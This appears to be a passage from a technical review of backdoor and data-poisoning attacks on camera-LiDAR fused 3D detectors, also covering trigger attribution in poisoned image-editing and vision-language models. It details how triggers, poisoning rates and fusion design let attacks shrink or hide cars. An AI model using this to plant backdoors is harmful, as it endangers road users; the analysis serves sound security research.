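That floor could be high. The match with whole numbers out of 49 suggests that, for resizing, the study counted shrunken boxes rather than measuring how much they shrank. It doesn't specify how much smaller a box must be to count. If any reduction counts, ordinary errors would put the floor near 50%, because a detector that errs equally often in both directions makes about half of its boxes too small.

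Other results in the study suggest that small reductions do count. Chaturvedi and colleagues re-implemented the 2022 attack on LiDAR detectors with their own sticker-like trigger and tested it on SECOND. The poisoned mAP was 86.83%, which requires the detector to find roughly 87% of the triggered cars with accurate boxes. Since the ASR was 34.29%, at least a fifth of the cars must have counted as attack successes even though their boxes still passed the accuracy test.

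The floor may also differ between networks. *BadFusion*, which defines ASR similarly, reports that three attacks it describes as ineffective scored 39% to 49% on MVX-Net but only 5% to 8% on another fused detector.

A simple correction shows where this matters. Let *f* be the share of boxes that would count as successes without any backdoor, and *s* the share of cars on which the trigger really works. If the two are independent, then

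$$\text{ASR} = s + (1-s)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\text{ASR}-f}{1-f}$$

With an assumed floor of 50% for both detectors, the resizing results become:

| Poisoning rate | Trigger works on VoxelNet | Trigger works on MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 88% | 92% |
| 10% | 80% | 38% |
| 5% | 40% | 30% |

At a 15% poisoning rate, the trigger still works on about nine cars in ten after the correction, with or without a camera, even if the floor is very high. With the same floor, the attack would fail on most cars at 5%, and it would fail on most cars against the fused detector even at 10%. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude instead that the attack stays highly effective at low poisoning rates.

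The correction is only an illustration, since the true floor is unknown and may change with the poisoning rate. If the floor were 50% on VoxelNet but 5% on MVX-Net, the trigger would work on 63% of cars on MVX-Net at 5% poisoning, and the fused detector would be the more vulnerable of the two. So the claim that fusion makes the attack harder depends on the floor, which one extra test run could have measured.

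A second control is missing too, since Chaturvedi and colleagues do not show the physical trigger to detectors trained on clean data.

### What the camera saw

The camera recorded the physical trigger during the test. This raises the question of whether the attack on MVX-Net worked only through the LiDAR.

The sticker's appearance could not act as a trigger, since the training images never contained it. If anything, the visible sticker should have made the attack harder, because MVX-Net attached image features of a bare car to the trigger's points during training but image features of a sticker during the test. The ASR of 95.91% suggests that this mismatch made little difference.

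Two results count against the attack working mainly through the image network, though the sticker could still have disturbed that network by covering part of the car. The attack scored 90% to 94% on detectors that have no camera. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested paper versions that looked much like the real trigger, and these reached only 46% to 51%. They don't name the detector in this comparison, but it was presumably MVX-Net, because the real trigger's score is 95.91%.

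The camera images were nearly the same in each case, so the gap of 45 to 50 points must come mostly from the LiDAR data. If the floor is near 50%, the paper versions may not have activated the backdoor at all.

Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the gap to reflectance. That is plausible, but their other results fit it less neatly:

| Version of the physical trigger | ASR |
|---|---|
| Coated, as used in the main tests | 95.91% |
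| Copper | 78.43% |
| Paper, three versions | 46.05% to 50.98% |
| Aluminium | 37.25% |

The study's formula for how reliably a material reflects the laser gives copper and aluminium almost the same score and ranks both above paper. But in the test, copper did twice as well as aluminium, which did worse than paper. Describing paper as non-reflective is also misleading, since its diffuse reflectance is about 0.75 in the study's optical data, compared with 0.95 for the coating.

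Four of these results match counts out of 51 rather than 49, which suggests that each version had its own small set of recordings. Differences in distance or angle between those sets could explain part of the disorder.

Distance does seem to matter. In a separate comparison, the ASR was 100% at close and far range but 80% in between. The dip at medium range is hard to explain unless the groups are so small that two or three failures lower the ASR by twenty points.

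A further experiment varied the reflectance values in the simulated training trigger but kept the physical trigger the same. With random values, the ASR on MVX-Net was still 91.83%. If the total is 49 samples, that is only two fewer successes than with the full simulation. A network trained on random values is unlikely to have learned to respond to one particular reflectance. The attack may therefore depend largely on the position and density of the extra points, and a bright coating may help mainly because it returns more points to the scanner.

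Which of the two point properties carries the trigger matters little for fusion, because both reach the network through the LiDAR, while the image shows a car with a sticker. The study does not include a direct check of the camera's role, which would be to erase the sticker from the test images and run MVX-Net again. An ASR that stayed near 96% would confirm that the camera's view of the trigger played no part.

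### Other kinds of fusion

All of this evidence comes from one fairly old fused detector. No replication of *MOBA* seems to have appeared by December 2026. There also seems to be no published test of a LiDAR-only trigger on bird's-eye-view fusion, or on fusion with transformers, which are networks that use attention to decide which features to combine. In *Mirage*, the newest study of LiDAR backdoors, Parsons and Li tested only detectors that use LiDAR alone and left transformer-based detectors to future work.

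Bird's-eye-view fusion ought to make a disappearance attack harder than it is on MVX-Net, because evidence of a car in the clean image can reach the later layers even where the LiDAR returned nothing. It should help less against resizing, since the network will probably still take the box's size from the point cloud.

Late fusion should also resist disappearance attacks better. But if the system took the dimensions of matched boxes from the LiDAR detector, a resizing attack like *MOBA*'s could succeed even though the camera detector worked perfectly.

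## A trigger present only in the camera image

In point-level fusion, a trigger in the image reaches the network only where the detector looks up image features for a LiDAR point, whereas a trigger in the point cloud enters it directly. In *BadFusion* (IJCAI 2024), Chaturvedi and colleagues found that some existing image backdoors failed against such detectors, then designed one that worked.

This is the clearest evidence so far that fusion can weaken a backdoor. The clean LiDAR data protect the network only by determining which parts of the image it uses. They don't expose the false image, though people usually hope a second sensor will do so.

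### What the lookup removes

Chaturvedi and colleagues give two reasons why an image trigger loses strength. One, which they call sparsity, is that LiDAR points are so few that most of the trigger's pixels have no point to carry them into the 3D network. The other is inconsistency: the points fall in slightly different places in every frame, so different pixels reach the network each time. This makes it harder for the network to learn to connect the trigger with the false label.

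Chaturvedi and colleagues' standard trigger is a patch of 15×15 pixels (225 in total). In most samples, they counted 25 to 35 pixels that remained after the lookup (11% to 16% of the patch), though the count ranged from 0 to about 60. A sample near the bottom of that range has a false label but little or no trigger for the network to learn from.

These counts come from BadFusion's own triggers, which take the lookup into account, so other triggers probably keep fewer pixels. *VPFNet* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports about 20,000 LiDAR points in the camera's view for KITTI, against more than 300,000 pixels. Roughly 6.7% of the pixels therefore have a point, and at this rate a 225-pixel patch would keep about 15 pixels. Dark paint lowers the rate because it absorbs the laser. One black car in the paper's example has 23 points on more than 900 pixels, so the same patch would keep at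 most about six.

A short calculation shows how large the inconsistency could be. If 30 of the 225 pixels survive in each frame, and chance decides which, the expected number that survive in both of two frames is

$$225\times\left(\frac{30}{225}\right)^2 = 4$$

Real laser beams sweep in regular lines, so the actual overlap will differ, but a detailed pattern would still rarely reach the network twice in the same form.

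Counting pixels overstates the loss, though, because each feature the network looks up covers much more than one pixel. The 25 to 35 figure is more useful as a count of the LiDAR points that carry some of the trigger.

### Four attacks on three detectors

In the main experiments, Chaturvedi and colleagues pasted the trigger onto cars in KITTI images and shrank the cars' labelled boxes by 75%, using a poisoning rate of 15%. They compared BadFusion with three earlier attacks at the same poisoning rate and trigger size: OptimizedTrigger, which comes from image classification, and BadDet and UntarOD, which target 2D object detectors.

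All three detectors attach image features to LiDAR data. MVX-Net does so for every point, Focals Conv-F only for the LiDAR features that it rates as important, and EPNet for every point but with a learned weight. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the clean mAP in brackets:

| Attack | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – (93.75%) | – (94.83%) | – (94.38%) |
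| OptimizedTrigger | 49.49% (18.90%) | 5.45% (94.74%) | 95.45% (95.41%) |
| BadDet | 39.32% (36.14%) | 6.91% (96.36%) | 5.93% (94.54%) |
| UntarOD | 46.74% (64.98%) | 7.89% (93.76%) | 92.03% (95.26%) |
| BadFusion | 95.28% (88.65%) | 90.54% (95.13%) | 92.44% (95.65%) |

(The paper's text gives 94.30% for BadFusion on EPNet, but in its results table that figure belongs to a version of the attack with access to the LiDAR data at test time.)

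Focals Conv-F provides the strongest evidence that fusion protects against these attacks. The three earlier attacks barely worked on it, and its mAP stayed between 93% and 95% even with the trigger present. The results for OptimizedTrigger and UntarOD are the informative ones, because both attacks succeeded on EPNet, so these versions can work on a fused detector. BadDet failed on all three detectors, which may be due to how Chaturvedi and colleagues re-implemented it.

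The attacks were not run on a camera-only detector, so it is unclear how much of the failure on Focals Conv-F comes from fusion and how much from other properties of the network.

### Shrunken boxes without a trigger

The earlier attacks failed differently on MVX-Net. Their success rates were 39% to 49%, but the detector's accuracy on clean data collapsed. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to predict smaller boxes whether or not the trigger was present.

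That would make sense if the network couldn't distinguish the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Suppose 15% of the labels give a car a quarter of its true length, width and height, and the network predicts the average. Its boxes are then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.89, of the correct size in each dimension. The overlap with the true box is 0.89³, or about 0.70, which is right at the usual threshold for cars in KITTI. An error of 11% in each dimension could be enough to ruin the mAP.

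This is only an illustration. The 75% reduction may refer to volume, which would make the error smaller, and the loss function in these experiments gives large errors less influence than simple averaging does. Focals Conv-F also kept its accuracy under the same kind of poisoning.

The collapse protects the victim only by making the attack easy to notice. A developer who tested the detector would see that it was broken and not deploy it, but would still have to find the poisoned data.

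It is also uncertain whether the earlier triggers caused the collapse. BadFusion's own trigger produced a similar one when Chaturvedi and colleagues changed which samples they poisoned. Clean mAP fell to 40.24% and the ASR to 60.57%. Another selection gave an ASR of 87.01%. For the main experiments, they had chosen samples by how much of the trigger survived the lookup, but they don't specify whether the earlier attacks used a similar selection. Part of BadFusion's lead on MVX-Net may therefore come from the choice of samples.

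### Matching the trigger to the lookup

BadFusion fits the trigger to the detector's sampling step. More LiDAR points land on it than on an ordinary trigger, and the network receives much the same signal whichever points land there, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the victim's laser beams will fall. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the attack access to the LiDAR data at test time, its success rate rose by less than two percentage points on each detector.

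Cars also disappeared from the output even though the clean point cloud still contained them. In the disappearance attack on MVX-Net, the attack success rate was 89.93% when the false labels moved the car's box farther away and 94.74% when they moved it closer. On coverage alone, LiDAR should be the better backup of the two sensors, so this result is strong evidence that an intact view of an object is not enough to keep it in the output.

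Focals Conv-F kept some resistance to BadFusion, with an mAP of 28% under attack compared with 3% for MVX-Net. To score 28%, a detector must place accurate boxes around roughly that share of the cars. Since the attack success rate was over 90%, nearly a fifth of the cars probably counted as attack successes even though their boxes were accurate.

Further tests on MVX-Net help separate the two mechanisms. With a slightly more varied pattern, BadFusion's ASR dropped from 95.28% to 79.51%, as expected if inconsistency matters. But when Chaturvedi and colleagues used that same pattern in the three earlier attacks, their ASR was still only 37% to 45%, so a consistent pattern is evidently not enough by itself.

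Surprisingly, training with a larger trigger, a patch of 20×20 pixels, lowered the ASR to 62.44%. This patch keeps more pixels after the lookup, mostly 38 to 55, so it should suffer less from sparsity. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider spread in the number of surviving pixels. That is possible, but each result seems to come from one training run, so chance may also have contributed.

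Changing the trigger size only at test time weakened the attack much less. After training with 15×15-pixel triggers, the ASR was 90.06% with a 10×10 trigger and 97.38% with a 30×30 trigger. If the survival rate stays at 11% to 16%, only 11 to 16 pixels of the 10×10 trigger survive. About a dozen LiDAR points were apparently enough to activate the backdoor once the network had learned it. The lookup seems to hinder the attack mainly by making the trigger harder to learn.

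This matters on the road, where a sticker covers more pixels as the car gets closer. However, all these tests used digitally edited KITTI images. Unlike *MOBA*, the study includes no recordings of a physical trigger, so it doesn't show how glare, dirt or viewing angle would affect the attack.

The trigger can also affect the wrong car. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that if two cars overlap in the image and the trigger lies in the shared area, the detector may shrink the neighbouring car's bounding box or miss the car entirely. This can easily happen with point-level fusion, which assigns image features by direction alone, so a LiDAR point on one car can pick up features from a trigger on the other.

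### Why EPNet resisted least

Tailoring the trigger to the lookup brought no clear advantage on EPNet, where OptimizedTrigger did slightly better than BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to interpolation. When a LiDAR point projects to a position between pixels, EPNet takes a weighted average of the features around that position (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). A point that lands just beside the trigger can therefore pick up some of it, which reduces sparsity.

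Interpolation is a plausible explanation for why EPNet was more vulnerable than MVX-Net, but only if MVX-Net didn't interpolate in the same way. Zhu and colleagues describe this interpolation as part of typical point-level fusion. It is also the default in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.models.fusion_layers.point_fusion*, an open-source version of MVX-Net's fusion method. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues used OpenMMLab's software at least for data augmentation, but they don't specify how their MVX-Net sampled the image.

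Training is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues designed EPNet to train its image network together with the rest of the detector, so false labels can change the image features. In the MVX-Net that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked, the main part of the image network was frozen, so the trigger had to stand out in features the network had already learned. Running EPNet once with interpolation switched off and once with its image network frozen would show which difference matters.

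EPNet also has a component that should have helped. At each LiDAR point, it computes a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the image features:

$$w=\sigma\big(W\tanh(UF_P+VF_I)\big)$$

*F_P* stands for the LiDAR features and *F_I* for the image features. *U*, *V* and *W* are learned weights, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the image features by *w* before joining them to the LiDAR features. Huang and colleagues added this weighting to suppress misleading image data, for example from poor lighting.

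In principle, the weight *w* could drop to zero where the image contradicts the point cloud. But if attending to the trigger helps the model fit the poisoned labels, training will raise *w* there instead. Two of the earlier attacks and BadFusion had success rates above 90% despite this weighting.

In the published version, Chaturvedi and colleagues write that such fusion methods "inherently provide a strong defense against backdoor attacks". Their results support a weaker claim, since UntarOD's success rate ranged from 8% to 92% across detectors that all attach image features to LiDAR data. The protection is a side effect of how a particular network samples and learns from its images, and an attacker who knows about the sampling can design an attack that evades the protection.

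### Little follow-up since 2024

Research on backdoors in 3D detection has mostly gone back to LiDAR. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi and colleagues cite BadFusion as the example of an image-side attack and then turn to the point cloud. Parsons and Li also attacked only LiDAR detectors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) names three studies of backdoors in spatial perception, all about LiDAR, and finds no dedicated defence against such attacks. (Three general-purpose defences hardly reduced BadFusion's success rate.)

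Khan and colleagues likewise describe attacks designed to exploit the fusion process as "relatively under-explored". As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated BadFusion or published a test of a camera-only backdoor on bird's-eye-view fusion.

### Would bird's-eye-view fusion protect as well?

Sparse LiDAR data probably does not remove any of a trigger that appears only in the camera image, because BEVFusion keeps image features that have no LiDAR point. This is an inference from the design. The image network that Liu and colleagues used outputs one feature for every 8×8 block of pixels, so a 15×15 patch in its input covers the area of about 3.5 features. BEVFusion copies each feature to 118 possible distances, which makes roughly 415 copies on the way to the bird's-eye-view map, and scales each copy down by the probability of its distance.

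The inconsistency should shrink as well. Liu and colleagues note that these copies stay in the same positions as long as the camera's calibration doesn't change, so they compute the positions in advance. Each spot in the image therefore always feeds the same cells of the map, wherever the laser beams fall. The estimated distances still vary from frame to frame and could blur the signal, but BEVFusion is trained jointly, as EPNet is, which may help it learn the trigger.

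The closest experiment to a camera-only backdoor tested normally trained detectors, without poisoning. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) optimised patches to fool six fused detectors through the camera alone. With a patch on the target object, the average confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the LiDAR data were clean. It fell from 0.714 to 0.219 for BEVFusion, which fuses features in bird's-eye view, and from 0.734 to 0.177 for PointAugmenting, which attaches image features to LiDAR points. By this measure, bird's-eye-view fusion was no more vulnerable than point-level fusion.

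Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they placed patches on background surfaces such as the road, optimising each patch for a scene in which the victim's vehicle stood still. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The mAP of another bird's-eye-view detector, also named BEVFusion but from a different group, fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The other four fused detectors' mAP changed by no more than about 0.01. If a backdoor could work the same way, a trigger on the road might affect cars that carry no trigger, which would be hard to achieve with MVX-Net.

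Evidence that a network is vulnerable to attacks without poisoning applies to backdoors better than evidence that it resists such attacks. These results show that the image can suppress an object that the LiDAR still records, even in a network trained without false labels. Training on poisoned data would reward the network for strengthening this effect. The comparison isn't exact, since Cheng and colleagues adapted their patches to a known network, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and relies on the network to learn it.

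Some evidence points in the other direction. *SABER* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-only detectors, cites earlier findings that bird's-eye-view representations generally improve robustness to altered pixels and patches. Those detectors had no LiDAR and no poisoned training data, so the findings provide little evidence about the lookup. But they are a reason not to assume that a network with denser image features is always easier to attack.

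A direct test would be to train BEVFusion on the data that UntarOD and OptimizedTrigger poisoned. If both attacks succeeded, that would suggest that the sparse lookup, not the clean LiDAR data, stopped them on Focals Conv-F.

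## Whether a fused model comes to rely on the poisoned sensor

In *BadFusion*, a trigger in the image alone controlled three detectors that start from the point cloud and only add image features to it. How much a detector needs a sensor's data to find cars need not predict whether a trigger in that data can activate a backdoor. A sensor that contributes little to ordinary detection may therefore still be enough for an attack.

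The toy detector used earlier to test the protective argument shows why. Its score was *s* = −1 + 3*ℓ* + 2*c* − *wt*, where *ℓ* and *c* stand for a car in the point cloud and in the image, and *t* for the trigger. Suppose the trigger is now in the image and the camera hardly matters for ordinary detection, so *c* has a weight of 0.1 instead of 2. An ordinary car scores 2.1, or 2.0 with the camera blacked out. But training still raises *w*, which is separate from the weight on *c*, because nothing else in the poisoned frames explains the false label. At *w* = 8, a triggered car scores −5.9, and the detector's confidence in it is about 0.3%.

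### Why joint training favours one sensor

Networks trained on several kinds of input (modalities) at once often learn to use one and neglect the rest. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in image-generating models, cites two 2022 analyses of this problem. *Modality Competition* (Yu Huang and colleagues) showed that standard joint training can lead a model to use only some of its modalities, which can make it less accurate. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng and colleagues) treats the problem as an imbalance in optimisation and corrects it by adjusting how fast the model learns from each modality.

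A small calculation shows where the imbalance comes from. Let a network predict the value 1 for a car by adding a LiDAR feature of strength *a* and a camera feature of strength *b*, with learned weights *u* and *v* that start at zero. Training by gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{du}{dt}=a\,(1-\hat y),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=b\,(1-\hat y),\qquad \hat y = au+bv$$

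Both weights depend on the same remaining error, 1 − *ŷ*, so they grow in the ratio *a* to *b*, and the two sensors contribute to the output in the ratio *a*² to *b*². If the LiDAR feature is three times as strong as the camera feature, it supplies nine-tenths of the prediction. The camera feature could have predicted the label perfectly by itself, but once LiDAR has removed most of the error, the camera branch has little left to learn from.

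The same rule should apply to triggers. If an attacker plants one in each sensor's data, both predict the same false label, and the network learns to rely mostly on the stronger one. If only one sensor's data contains a trigger, that trigger still has to outweigh the evidence of a car, but no other input gives the network an easier way to fit the false label. This holds even if the network relies less on that sensor to detect ordinary cars.

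### What fused detectors lose without one sensor

Researchers usually measure ordinary reliance on a sensor by removing its data and seeing how far accuracy falls. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested seven standard fused detectors this way on nuScenes. With both sensors, the detectors scored 66.8% to 70.9% mAP. They still scored 56.2% to 62.4% with the camera images blacked out, but none scored above 0.1% with an empty point cloud.

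Images can be used to detect objects without LiDAR, since a camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison reached 32.6%. The fused detectors produced almost no correct boxes from the same kind of images, so they had not learned to detect objects from images alone.

Training can change how much a fused model relies on each sensor. For their own design, Zhang and colleagues first train a separate camera pathway and then train the model to merge it with the LiDAR data. This design still reaches 32.8% to 34.7% mAP when LiDAR is missing. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained with modality dropout, which randomly removes a sensor's data during training, keeps 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras.

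A score of zero on an empty point cloud probably understates how much a standard detector uses its cameras. Some of the collapse may occur because such an input is unlike anything in the training data. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, BEVFusion made good use of the images with only a tenth of the LiDAR points left, scoring 50.1% compared with 35.6% for its camera-only version.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion on the same thinned point clouds, which shows how much the camera adds as the LiDAR data get worse. With the full point clouds, the fused version leads by 3.8 percentage points of mAP. The lead grows to 7.0 with 60% of the LiDAR points removed and to 16.0 with 90% removed. The fused model therefore relies more on the camera where LiDAR returns few points, as it does from a distant or very dark car.

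An image trigger might affect the detection of such cars more, at least in bird's-eye-view fusion, which keeps image features that have no matching LiDAR point. In point-level fusion, the trigger could have less effect on them, because fewer points carry less of it into the network. No one seems to have tested either prediction.

Results are less consistent when only part of the LiDAR view is lost. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) kept only the points in a 90-degree sector in front of the vehicle, because no model they tried worked without any LiDAR points. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, and that of TransFusion, another fused detector, fell from 64.5% to 3.4%. Zhang and colleagues kept a 120-degree sector, and both detectors scored about 20%. That is roughly what one would expect if the detectors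 worked normally within that third of the circle and found nothing outside it. The extra 30 degrees can't easily explain the difference between the two studies, so details of the test or the training must matter as well.

In all of these tests, the point cloud matters more than the image. This weakens the earlier expectation that bird's-eye-view fusion would better resist disappearance attacks made through LiDAR. Image evidence reaches the later layers of a bird's-eye-view model, but those layers don't turn it into boxes without LiDAR support. However, a triggered car still returns its usual points, so its case is closer to a damaged point cloud than to a missing one.

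### How the less important sensor can mislead

Removing a sensor's data measures how much the sensor contributes on average when it works, but wrong data can change the output much more than that, and an attacker cares about how large that change can be.

A fused model can show slight signs of relying on a faulty sensor even without an attack. In Xie and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion scored 0.679 on the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) when its camera images were artificially darkened. NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. A LiDAR-only version scored 0.693, so using the dark images was worse than using no cameras.

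Deliberate changes to an image do more damage than ordinary faults. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, tested BEVFusion with twelve common image faults such as blur, noise and compression. The worst of them lowered its NDS by 3.7 points on a scale of 100. A simple one-step attack that changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels lowered it by 10.0 points. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, lost 30.6 points under the same attack. The clean point cloud evidently prevented much of the damage to BEVFusion, but a developer who had tested only ordinary faults would have underestimated the remaining loss.

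In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (ICLR 2024), Cheng and colleagues attacked six fused detectors through the camera because it is considered the less important sensor and is cheaper to tamper with. They argue that a fused model is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor. Patches they placed on the target object worked against all six detectors, although the LiDAR data were clean.

Four of the six detectors also appear in the sensor-removal tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the two kinds of measurement can be set side by side:

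| Detector | Share of mAP kept without cameras | Confidence in the target lost to an image patch |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 91% | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 87% | 83% |
| BEVFusion (a second design of that name) | 84% | 76% |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 84% | 69% |

The better the detectors managed without images, the worse they resisted the patch. TransFusion, which loses the least performance without cameras, was misled almost as badly as the camera-only BEVFormer, whose confidence in the target fell by 90%. Four detectors are too few to establish an inverse relationship, and the two studies didn't use the same trained networks. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a sensor can do little harm if the detector relies on it only slightly.

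TransFusion's design may explain this. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the network first generates boxes from the LiDAR features and then refines them with relevant image features. Without LiDAR there is nothing to refine, and mAP drops to 0.1%. With LiDAR, an image patch can push the confidence in a box close to zero. Image features can therefore suppress a box but not generate one. That is enough for a backdoor with an image trigger to make a car disappear, but making the model detect a car where the LiDAR records empty road would probably be harder.

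Detectors also differ in which parts of the image are vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues mapped these areas by having an algorithm alter the whole image, with a penalty on the amount of change, so that alterations remained only where they lowered the detector's confidence most. In four of the detectors, the vulnerable areas were mainly the objects themselves. In the two called BEVFusion, they were spread over the whole scene, including the road, which fits the finding that patches on the road harmed only these two. Removing a sensor would not reveal this difference, because that test gives only one average for each detector.

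In another test, they replaced the front-camera image in 30 recorded frames with their own photographs of pedestrians standing in matching positions, and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Confidence in the pedestrians averaged 0.672 in the ordinary photographs and 0.217 in those with a printed patch. The attack still worked after the patch was printed and photographed, although the LiDAR data came from a different scene that only resembled the staged one.

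None of this work involved poisoned training. Chaturvedi and colleagues did use it in *BadFusion*, but they did not report how their three detectors perform without images. The evidence that a detector depends mostly on LiDAR and the evidence that a backdoor depends on the camera therefore still come from different networks. The closest substitute is the original evaluation of MVX-Net, where images added less than eight points of average precision, a modest contribution given that the camera trigger later succeeded 95% of the time.

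### Which of two triggers controls the backdoor

If the training data contain triggers in both modalities, a high success rate does not show which trigger the model relies on. The most careful measurements of this come from image editing. Wang and colleagues poisoned InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They fine-tuned it on celebrity portraits, where the correct output was the unchanged portrait. Poisoned samples had a patch in the picture, a rare word or phrase in the text, or both, and the attacker's intended output was a picture of a cat.

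They define backdoor modality collapse as the case in which triggers in only some modalities control the backdoor and the rest have a negligible effect. To detect it, they give the trained model each test picture four times: with no trigger, with the image trigger, with the text trigger and with both. For each set of triggers *S*, they compute a score *v*(*S*), the output's similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the correct output. They measure similarity with CLIP, a network that represents pictures as vectors.

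The next step borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. With two modalities *I* (image) and *T* (text), the image trigger's attribution is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

This is the average of what the image trigger achieves by itself and what it adds when the text trigger is already there. The text attribution *φ_T* swaps the roles, and the two attributions add up to the total effect, *v*(*I*,*T*) − *v*(∅). A separate interaction score measures whether the pair does more than the sum of its parts:

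$$\mathcal I=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

Wang and colleagues used two ways of poisoning. In both-trigger poisoning, every poisoned sample contains both triggers. In either-trigger poisoning there are three groups of equal size, with the image trigger, the text trigger or both, so a stated rate of 5% means 15% poisoned samples in all. These are the results at 5%:

| Trigger pair | Poisoning | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction |
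|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box and rare word | both-trigger | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 |
| White box and rare word | either-trigger | 0.0060 | 0.9743 | −0.0089 |
| Eyeglasses and word | both-trigger | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 |
| Eyeglasses and word | either-trigger | 0.1200 | 0.7376 | −0.2174 |
| Stop sign and phrase | both-trigger | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 |
| Stop sign and phrase | either-trigger | 0.0043 | 0.9280 | −0.0094 |

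The text trigger accounts for nearly all of the backdoor's effect, including at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. This is not very surprising for both-trigger poisoning, because every poisoned sample contains the text trigger, so a model can fit all of them while ignoring the patch.

In the either-trigger setting, one group of samples pairs the patch alone with the cat, and a model that ignores the patch gets all of these wrong. Yet two of the three patches had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models with one trigger at a time, the image triggers succeeded on 61% to 78% of triggered samples and the text triggers on 99.6%. The model could therefore learn each patch, but in most cases it failed to do so when the text trigger was in the same training data.

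The image trigger was redundant once the text trigger was present, but it did no real harm to the attack. Rearranging the two formulas gives the image trigger's effect by itself, *φ_I* − 𝓘/2, and its extra effect once the text trigger is present, *φ_I* + 𝓘/2. With either-trigger poisoning, the eyeglasses patch had a moderate effect alone (0.229) and added almost nothing to the text trigger (0.011). Across all 18 settings in the study, the extra effect lies between about −0.003 and +0.067. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the negative interaction scores as a sign that the triggers interfere with each other and call combining them "slightly counterproductive".

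An attacker who wants either trigger alone to activate the backdoor should hope for a negative interaction. If each trigger alone succeeded every time, scoring 1, and the pair also scored 1, the interaction would be −1.

They suggest this happens because text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, as in modality competition, and because the model discards fine image details that are hard to align with text. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either, for instance by slowing the model's learning from text.

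### Would the same happen with a camera and a LiDAR?

A similar pattern appeared in models that answer questions about pictures. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested attacks whose trigger had one part in the text and one in the image, at a poisoning rate of 1%. When the planted behaviour was a refusal to answer, the text part alone succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, and the image part alone never did.

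This looks like the same collapse, but it is weaker evidence of competition. At 1% poisoning, a small patch without a text trigger also failed, succeeding 0% of the time on one model and 5.2% on the other. At 5%, the same kind of patch succeeded 99.3% of the time on the first model. The image part may therefore have been too weak for the models to learn at 1%, with or without a text trigger.

Text dominated less when the backdoor made the model replace one concept in the picture with another. In one such attack on LLaVA-1.5, the success rates were 0.1% with no trigger, 8.3% with the image part, 47.7% with the text part and 62.5% with both. By the formulas above, the attributions are 0.115 for the image and 0.509 for the text. The interaction is +0.066, meaning that the two parts together raised the success rate somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects, so the negative interactions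 in the diffusion study are not a general rule.

There are several reasons to doubt that either result carries over to driving. These models are trained to follow text as an instruction, but camera and LiDAR data only describe the scene. A rare word also reaches the network in the same form every time, while both sensors' readings of a pattern on a moving car vary. Finally, Wang and colleagues only fine-tuned the already trained editing model to produce one fixed picture in place of another, whereas a detector has to tie the false label to one place in a scene with many objects.

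The same competition could well occur in a fused detector, since it requires only two triggers that predict the same label. It is hard to predict which sensor's trigger would dominate. The detector's normal reliance on LiDAR suggests the LiDAR trigger would, but the image attacks cast doubt on that inference. In the diffusion study, the trigger that worked better alone also dominated when the two were combined. On MVX-Net, the image trigger from *BadFusion* and the LiDAR trigger from *MOBA* have almost equal reported success, and the two studies used different test data and measures of success, so their results don't indicate which trigger the network would learn first.

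### The four tests a fused detector needs

The method transfers more easily than the results. For a detector, the attack success rate (ASR) can take the place of the similarity score. Suppose someone trained a fused detector on frames with triggers in both sensors and measured these rates (the numbers are invented):

| Trigger present at test time | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| LiDAR only | 0.90 |
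| Camera only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.92 |

The attributions and the interaction are then

$$\phi_{\text{LiDAR}}=\tfrac12(0.90-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.92-0.05)=0.875$$

$$\phi_{\text{camera}}=\tfrac12(0.05-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.92-0.90)=0.025$$

$$\mathcal I=0.92-0.90-0.05+0.02=-0.01$$

The two attributions add up to 0.90, the rise in ASR from no trigger to both. The attack is a LiDAR backdoor that clean LiDAR data would stop almost completely and clean camera data would barely weaken. Anyone who measured only the last row would instead report an attack on two sensors with a 92% success rate.

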